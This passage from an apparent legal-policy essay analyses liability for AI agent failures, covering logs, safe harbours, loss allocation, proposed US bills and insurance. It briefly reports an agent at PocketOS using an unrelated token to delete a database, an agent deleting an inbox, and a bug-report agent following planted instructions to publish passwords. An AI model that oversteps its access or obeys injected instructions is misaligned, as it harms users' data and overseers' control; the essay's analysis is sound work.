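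AIUC recommends relying on records of tool calls, permissions, policy decisions and human approvals, and treating a model's account of its reasoning as unverified. At PocketOS, such records would have shown whether Cursor's guardrail was switched on, which the agent's "confession" did not.

### Keeping the log trustworthy

A log that stores the full comment can itself cause a leak, because it holds another copy of the passwords. The deployer can encrypt that copy or replace it with a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the text. The investigator can then check whether a surviving copy of the comment matches the fingerprint. The calculation should use a secret key so that someone who steals the log can't use the fingerprint to test guesses at the passwords.

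Fingerprints can also reveal tampering. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the function that calculates the new one. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A deployer that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. AIUC-1 makes tamper protection optional. An earlier version of the requirement did too, according to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*.

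American courts generally accept records that a business keeps routinely, and a qualified person can certify that a computer system produced them reliably. The other side can still argue that a log is incomplete or altered. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

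Routine deletion of logs is a more common danger. A deployer might delete its logs after a few months, but a customer may discover a leak long after it happened and have years to sue. Good logs would also help with the audit trails that Ferguson emphasises. Logs can be used against the company that keeps them, but without them a careful deployer may be unable to prove that Microsoft was at fault.

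### *The T.J. Hooper*

The main American precedent on industry practice concerns two tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of them. Radio weather forecasts would have led careful captains to seek shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but he wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care is required.

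Following a standard is therefore evidence of care, but does not prove it. Suppose the deployer of the bug-report agent has an AIUC-1 certificate but never checked the agent's labels. An injured customer could argue that checking them would have cost $3,000 and prevented a much larger loss. A jury could agree, even though the standard does not require labels and few other deployers check them.

Failing to follow a voluntary standard doesn't prove carelessness either. A customer could cite IMDA's advice to show that companies knew about refusal by default and could afford it. The deployer could reply that Singapore wrote the framework for organisations operating there. A US court would probably give more weight to a finished NIST standard, especially one widely adopted by similar companies. A concept paper would carry less weight because its purpose is to collect comments. The date matters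 too, since a court should not judge a leak in March 2026 by advice that first appeared in June.

OWASP's list may be most useful in showing what a company could have foreseen. California's AB 316 still lets a company argue that nobody could have predicted the harm, but that defence is much weaker if the harm resembles an entry on a widely publicised list of risks.

The rules are stricter when a legislature makes a standard compulsory. In many states, breaking a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred and to protect people like the victim. The claimant must still prove that the violation caused the loss.

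Complying with a standard may not help a defendant against a product liability claim. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a carpenter fell through a scaffold and sued its makers. Pennsylvania's highest court held that they could not defend the design by showing that it met industry standards, because strict liability depends on the product, not on how careful the maker was. Under that rule, Microsoft could not cite AIUC-1 to defend FIDES's public default against a strict liability claim in Pennsylvania, though it might cite the standard in a negligence case. Many other states allow evidence of compliance in both types of claim.

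A standard can also become binding by contract. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence purchasing requirements and regulators' expectations. If a bank's contract requires its supplier to follow a NIST overlay, a supplier that ignores it breaks the contract, and no jury has to decide what reasonable care would have been.

### Ohio's safe harbour

A safe harbour gives a company more certainty than evidence of care does. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach of personal information. To qualify, a business must have a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The programme's required contents depend partly on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

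The business has to prove it met these conditions. If it does, the claim fails even though the customer's data leaked. A business also has a year to adapt when NIST or another body revises its framework. Companies need that time, but it means the protection can lag behind new types of attack.

For the bug-report agent, the defence would mainly help the deployer. It could apply if a misconfiguration or a careless approval exposed customers' personal information. It would not cover a claim for breach of contract, a deleted folder, or a leak of passwords that involved no personal information. Microsoft would rarely need the defence for downloaded software, since it does not hold the customers' data.

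AIUC-1 is not on Ohio's list. NIST's overlays might become relevant indirectly, because they adapt SP 800-53, which is. Following the agent overlay could help a deployer prove that its programme suited the risks of agents. If the deployer ignored the overlay, the customer could use that to argue that the programme was unsuitable.

Utah has a defence similar to Ohio's. Connecticut protects businesses only from punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Texas gives similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

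Texas also has a safe harbour for AI. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they find a violation through testing or internal review and substantially follow NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not affect a customer's private lawsuit.

### Independent verification bodies

Under Ohio's law, a business can write its own security programme and defend it in court later. Alternatively, an outside body could check the AI before anything goes wrong. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to choose and pay one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that was too lenient.

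California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have had legal protection against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law before the two-year legislative session ended in November 2026. If it did not, its supporters would have to introduce a new one.

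Under that early version, a certificate would not have protected anyone from a claim over the bug-report agent's most likely failure, a leak of customer records, because a leak is neither a personal injury nor property damage. A certificate could have mattered if a thief used a leaked password to switch off a customer's cold store. Even then, the protection was for developers, so a deployer would have had to show that it counted as a developer because it had built the agent.

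### Whether safe harbours reward paperwork

The case for safe harbours starts with the uncertainty that *The T.J. Hooper* leaves. A deployer can spend heavily on security and learn only after a leak whether a jury considers it enough. With a clear rule, a small software project can budget for precautions, insurers can price the risk, and companies benefit from improving their security before anyone is hurt.

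However, companies may meet the conditions on paper without reducing the risk. According to myctrl.tools, typical evidence for AIUC-1's logging requirement was a screenshot of the logging code or settings. A screenshot can show that logging was on, but not that an investigator could use the log to tell a misconfiguration from an enforcement fault. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society.

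The earlier negligence example shows how much the conditions matter. In that example, a $3,000 check of the labels cuts the annual chance of a $400,000 leak from 2% to 0.5%. We assume that a court would make the project pay for the whole leak if it had not checked its labels, and for none of it if it had. Writing a security programme costs another $1,000.

| Legal rule | Project's expected annual cost if it checks the labels | If it does not |
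|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $3,000 | 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000 |
| Safe harbour for a written programme alone | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Safe harbour for a written programme and checked labels | $4,000 | $8,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, the project saves money by checking its labels. A safe harbour that requires only a document reverses that incentive, because the project can skip the check and pay $1,000. Its customers' expected losses then rise from $2,000 to $8,000 a year, and the customers can't recover those losses. If the safe harbour also requires the check, the project has good reason to make it, and for the extra $1,000 it knows what a court will accept.

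Real safe harbours fall between these examples. Ohio requires reasonable conformity, so a court can look beyond the written programme to whether the business followed it. A judge could deny the defence to a deployer that promised in its programme to review every tool but never opened the label settings. However, if the framework doesn't mention labels, a deployer could follow it faithfully and still have the gap.

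A safe harbour for agent platforms would be easier to justify if it required a label on every tool, refusal of unlabelled data by default, and a log that includes allowed calls, because others can check all three after a leak. It would still deny compensation to some injured customers, who had no say in which standard the deployer followed.

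## Arguments over who should bear the loss

Under current law, a customer whose records leak through the bug-report agent often recovers little, and a liability cap can leave the deployer with most of the cost even when the platform failed. Whether the law should work this way depends on who should pay the injured customer and, separately, who should bear the cost once the companies have made their claims against each other.

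### The platform developer

The case for making Microsoft or AWS pay has four steps:

1. The platform developer promised that its code would control where data goes, and deployers gave agents access to private data because of that promise.
2. It chose the default settings.
3. It can spread a loss over many customers, while the same loss could ruin one of them.
4. A company in this position should pay when private data escapes.

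A company's promise to enforce a data-flow policy is a convincing reason for that company to bear the loss when enforcement fails. The injured customer never read the promise, but that matters less than in misrepresentation law, because without the promise the deployer might have kept the agent away from customer records. The promise is a weak reason when the agent gives bad advice that the policy allows, since neither company promised to prevent that.

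The argument from defaults applies when someone forgets a label, because Microsoft decided how FIDES treats a missing label, but it doesn't apply when the deployer itself raised the cap on `post_comment`.

A company that charges for its product can easily spread losses among its customers. AWS could recover a $400,000 loss by charging 1,000 customers $400 more each. Microsoft gives Agent Framework away, so it would have to recover the money through its other products. A small company that publishes a free framework may have no other products. Spreading losses also makes careful deployers pay for losses that careless ones cause, unless the platform developer can tell them apart and charge them different prices.

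Platform developers can object that they cannot see the customer's data. Microsoft does not know whether a file contains passwords, and it may not even know that a particular agent exists. This objection is sound when a deployer has labelled a private file as public. It fails when the policy was enforced incorrectly or a label was forgotten, because Microsoft can test its own code and choose a cautious default for unlabelled files without seeing any of them.

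### The deployer

The case against the deployer starts from control:

1. The deployer decides which files the agent can read, how to label them and whether the agent can post in public.
2. It uses the agent for its own benefit.
3. An organisation that acts through others should answer for what they do on its behalf.
4. The deployer should therefore pay for harm its agent causes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, defends the third step, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for mistakes its human writers make in summaries and is bound by contracts its human representatives sign. If it could escape liability by using AI instead, it would have a reason to replace people with software even where the software made more mistakes. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable.

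Schneier cites a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. But Google developed the model, built the search product and published the summaries, so the court did not have to divide a loss between companies. The ruling supports making the deployer pay the customer but does not settle whether the deployer should then recover the money from someone else.

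Deployers can object that they relied on the platform's guarantee. That is a reason to let the deployer recover from AWS, but not a good reason to reject the customer's claim against the deployer, because the customer entrusted the records to the deployer and only the deployer chose AWS. Similarly, a hospital that injures a patient with a faulty pump can compensate the patient and then claim against the pump's manufacturer.

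This arrangement works only if the deployer can recover its loss through the second claim. If the contract caps that claim at $6,000, the deployer bears any loss above that amount, even though the mistake was AWS's. A small software project may also be unable to pay the customer at all. These problems are arguments for limiting caps when the platform's own code failed, and for letting the customer sue the platform developer directly.

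### The user

Suppose the maintainer approved the comment that contained the passwords. The case against the maintainer is short:

1. The maintainer approved the release.
2. The maintainer could have refused.
3. Whoever makes the final decision to do something harmful should answer for the harm.

The second step is the weak point because people can meaningfully refuse a request only if it shows what the agent will publish, and their attention fades after dozens of harmless requests.

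The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors rather than the automation that had left them so little practice.

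The person at the controls may still deserve some blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Watching a machine is dull work, and a company that assigns someone to do it can expect their attention to lapse.

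The maintainer of the bug-report agent is unlikely to pay the damages personally, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes. The greater danger is that Microsoft, the platform developer, could blame the leak on the maintainer's approval. The deployer would then bear the loss, even if the approval request had hidden the passwords.

Users should still bear some responsibility. If the request displayed the passwords in full and the maintainer received only three requests a week, it would be fair to call the approval careless. A platform developer that wants to rely on a user's approval should therefore have to show what the request displayed and how many other requests the user was answering.

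### The model provider

A case against the model provider could run like this:

1. Its training shaped how the model reacts to planted instructions and unexpected problems.
2. It can improve the model for every agent that uses it, which no deployer can do.
3. A company that shapes a decision should share responsibility for the result.

The provider can answer that it did not choose how to use the model, which could not have published anything without the `post_comment` tool. This defense is especially strong when the enforcement code fails, because FIDES is meant to contain a model that follows an attacker's instructions. A platform developer that sells this protection cannot reasonably blame the leak on the model for following such instructions.

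The case against the provider is stronger when the policy permits the harmful action. At PocketOS, Anthropic's model found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a database. Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask in that situation, but it did not decide what the token could do or where PocketOS kept it.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which several parties share control over an agent and none has a complete view of what it does. The problem is greater for a model's decisions than for a declared policy with good logs.

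### What 272 experts thought

A survey of 272 experts from 37 countries supports putting more responsibility on the companies that develop AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked them about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

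Of the 272 experts, 106 claimed expertise in leaks and other privacy harms, and 103 in security vulnerabilities. For each risk they knew about, they rated how responsible seven groups were, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). A rating counted as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median.

| Group | Typical median rating for responsibility |
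|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 |
| Users | At most 3 |
| People affected by AI without using it | 2–3 |

These patterns hold across nearly all the risks and are not specific to privacy and security. The experts also rated users and affected people the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5. Saeri and colleagues point out that those best placed to prevent harm are therefore not those who suffer it, so developers have too little reason to be careful.

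Some experts disagreed about the risks that matter for the bug-report agent. One considered the deployer primarily responsible for privacy because it designs the whole path of the data, including what it collects, what it hides from the model and how long it keeps logs. Responsibility, this expert wrote, "should track control over exposure". Another objected to the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security, arguing that the vulnerability lies in the surrounding system, not the model.

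The dissenters' reasoning fits a data-flow policy better than the overall result does. The survey asked about AI in general, and none of its seven groups neatly matches the maker of an agent platform. Microsoft could count as a developer of specialised AI, and AWS as an infrastructure provider.

The survey also measured responsibility for addressing a risk, which combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. It did not cover who should compensate victims. A government can have a duty to regulate agents without owing money to everyone whose data leaks. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

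### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a financial reason to take the precaution, whether or not it is to blame.

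The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that 1,000 deployers use FIDES, that a leak costs $400,000, and that each deployer has a 2% chance of one every year. Forgotten labels account for 1 percentage point of this, wrong labels for 0.5, careless approvals for 0.4 and enforcement faults for 0.1. Three precautions are available:

- Microsoft makes "private" the default for unlabelled data. This costs Microsoft $200,000 a year, or $200 per deployer, and each deployer spends another $500 dealing with extra refusals.
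- Each deployer reviews all its labels for $3,000.
- Each maintainer spends two more minutes on each of 3,000 approval requests. That takes 100 hours, which cost $5,000, and prevents half of the careless approvals.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Annual cost per deployer | Expected loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private default | Platform developer | $700 | 0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000 |
| Labelling review | Deployer | $3,000 | 0.015 × $400,000 = $6,000 |
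| Slower approvals | User | $5,000 | 0.002 × $400,000 = $800 |

For forgotten labels, the platform developer is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It can do so by changing the default. Reviewing the labels prevents more leaks than a new default does, but only because a review also finds labels that are wrong.

The precautions can also work together. With a private default, a forgotten label causes a refusal that someone will notice, so the deployer has to review only the tools marked public. Suppose this shorter review costs $1,200.

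| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of a leak | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Private default | $700 | 1% | $4,000 | $4,700 |
| Full labelling review | $3,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Private default and shorter review | $1,900 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $3,900 |
| The same, with slower approvals | $6,900 | 0.3% | $1,200 | $8,100 |

The best result in the table requires care from both companies, and a rule that always makes the same company pay will not produce it. If Microsoft paid for every leak, deployers would have no financial reason to review their labels, and the total would be $4,700. If deployers paid for every leak, Microsoft would have less reason to change the default. A better rule would make Microsoft pay for leaks that a private default would have stopped and deployers pay for leaks caused by wrong labels. Comparative fault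 can have a similar effect if juries divide the blame accurately.

Microsoft could reply that any deployer can already select the private default in a minute, which makes the deployer the cheapest cost avoider. That is true of deployers who know about the setting, but a programmer who forgets a label is also likely to overlook the setting, and Microsoft can solve the problem for all 1,000 deployers with one decision.

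Slower approvals make the total slightly worse than taking no precautions at all. They would be worth their cost only if a leak cost more than

$5,000 ÷ 0.002 = $2.5 million

which might be true for a hospital. Microsoft might achieve the same reduction much more cheaply by redesigning the request to display the full comment and highlight any passwords. If the redesign cost $150,000 a year, or $150 per deployer, it would also prevent $800 of expected losses. In that case the cheapest way to prevent careless approvals is in the hands of the platform developer, not the person who clicks.

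Enforcement faults are the simplest case, because Microsoft can test its code once, sparing 1,000 deployers from each doing the same work. Harmful actions that the policy permits are the hardest. The model provider might reduce them through training, and the deployer might by removing a tool, but nobody knows in advance which bad decisions to expect. At PocketOS, the easiest precaution may have been for the hosting company, Railway, to apply its 48-hour delay to every deletion.

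Courts applying Calabresi's test rarely have reliable figures for any of these costs. The cheapest cost avoider may be a volunteer with no money to pay damages. The test also works through the threat of damages, so it has no effect on losses that the law does not compensate. If a company loses sales because its plans leaked, and no court will award damages for that, neither Microsoft nor the deployer will include the loss in its calculation.

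### The SAFE AI Act and the AI LEAD Act

Two proposals in the US Congress would put more of the loss on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger rules. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

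This would help an injured customer who has no contract with anyone in the chain. If the bug-report agent published the customer's records, the customer could argue that the model provider had not intended this. But the provider might then have to pay for a leak that happened because a deployer forgot a label or Microsoft's code had a bug. Unless the provider could recover the money from them, neither the deployer nor Microsoft would have much reason to improve. The provider could also argue that the model followed an instruction, as designed, and that the attacker intended the result. The strength of that argument would depend heavily on the final wording of "unintended".

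The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would, like the Restatement, require claimants in design cases to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the product.

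The AI LEAD Act would suit the dispute over FIDES's default, because a private default is an obvious alternative design. Its main benefit would be to end the argument over whether AI software is a product. One objection is that the design test applies at the time of sale or distribution, which is hard to identify for a cloud service like AgentCore that changes continually. Another is that a better design is much harder to prove for a model than for a default setting. The Act's rule for deployers also does not cover simple carelessness, such as forgetting a label, because that is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. A customer would still have to sue the deployer for ordinary negligence.

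Opponents of both proposals can argue that liability will discourage useful products. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, calls this the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is persuasive for a company that earns money from everyone its product helps, but weaker for the developer of a free toolkit, who would pay for the harm, receive only a small part of the benefit, and might therefore stop publishing it.

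Neither proposal is law, and the AI LEAD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Several other proposals would divide the loss differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from agents, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.
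- A Senate draft from September would also create a duty of care for AI companies, but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would protect developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

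The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has written model bills for state legislatures. One would treat advanced models as products and let courts hold everyone in the chain jointly liable. This would address the many-hands problem, because the victim could collect in full from any of them. Another would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harms, so it would not cover an ordinary leak. According to the institute's summary, that bill would also cancel contracts that make others indemnify a developer of advanced models. If lawmakers extended that rule to agent platforms, AWS could no longer pass an injured customer's claim to the deployer.

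### What insurers cover and exclude

Whatever rule the law adopts, a deployer may be able to insure against its share of the loss. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li assigns agent losses to existing types of insurance policy. Li treats an agent leaking its credentials as a cyber insurance claim, and an agent sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong person as a claim under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services.

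| Loss | Most likely policy | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes customer records | Cyber | The insurer may refuse to pay if the deployer misdescribed its security |
| The agent gives a paying client harmful advice | E&O | Some policies exclude AI |
| The agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file | Cyber or E&O | General liability policies usually do not treat data as property |
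| A thief uses a leaked password to switch off a cold store | General liability | Exclusions for data leaks or generative AI may apply |

Many older policies do not mention AI, so a claim depends on their general wording. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, partly by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, for errors and omissions (E&O) and some other policies, that applies to almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so two deployers using the same agent may have very different cover.

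Other insurers explicitly cover AI. Policies from the cyber insurer Coalition have expressly included security failures caused by AI since 2024. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered insurance against AI errors through Lloyd's of London since 2025, and AIUC links its certificates to insurance for agents.

Li writes that insurers find agents hard to price because their behaviour is unpredictable and they leave few records. He mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and whose actions were not straightforward to reconstruct. A declared data-flow policy with a complete log should help with both problems, though it would not make the agent's permitted actions more predictable. The insurer could check whether the deployer had labelled every tool and turned off trial mode, and charge less if it had.

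Deployers must describe their security accurately when they apply for insurance. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued a manufacturer that had claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Travelers said the claim was untrue, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy as though it had never existed. A deployer that told its insurer "our platform blocks all leaks of private data" while FIDES was in trial mode could lose its cover in the same way.

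Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. A bug in AgentCore's enforcement code could cause leaks at thousands of deployers on the same day, as CrowdStrike's update crashed computers around the world. Insurers may respond by limiting what they will pay for a failure at a shared supplier. Deployers would then have less protection against these failures than against ones they can do more to prevent.

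An insurer that pays a deployer's loss can usually take over the deployer's claim against the platform developer. But the insurer gets no greater rights than the deployer had, so the liability cap still applies. If AWS's code caused the leak, deployers would bear most of the cost through their premiums.
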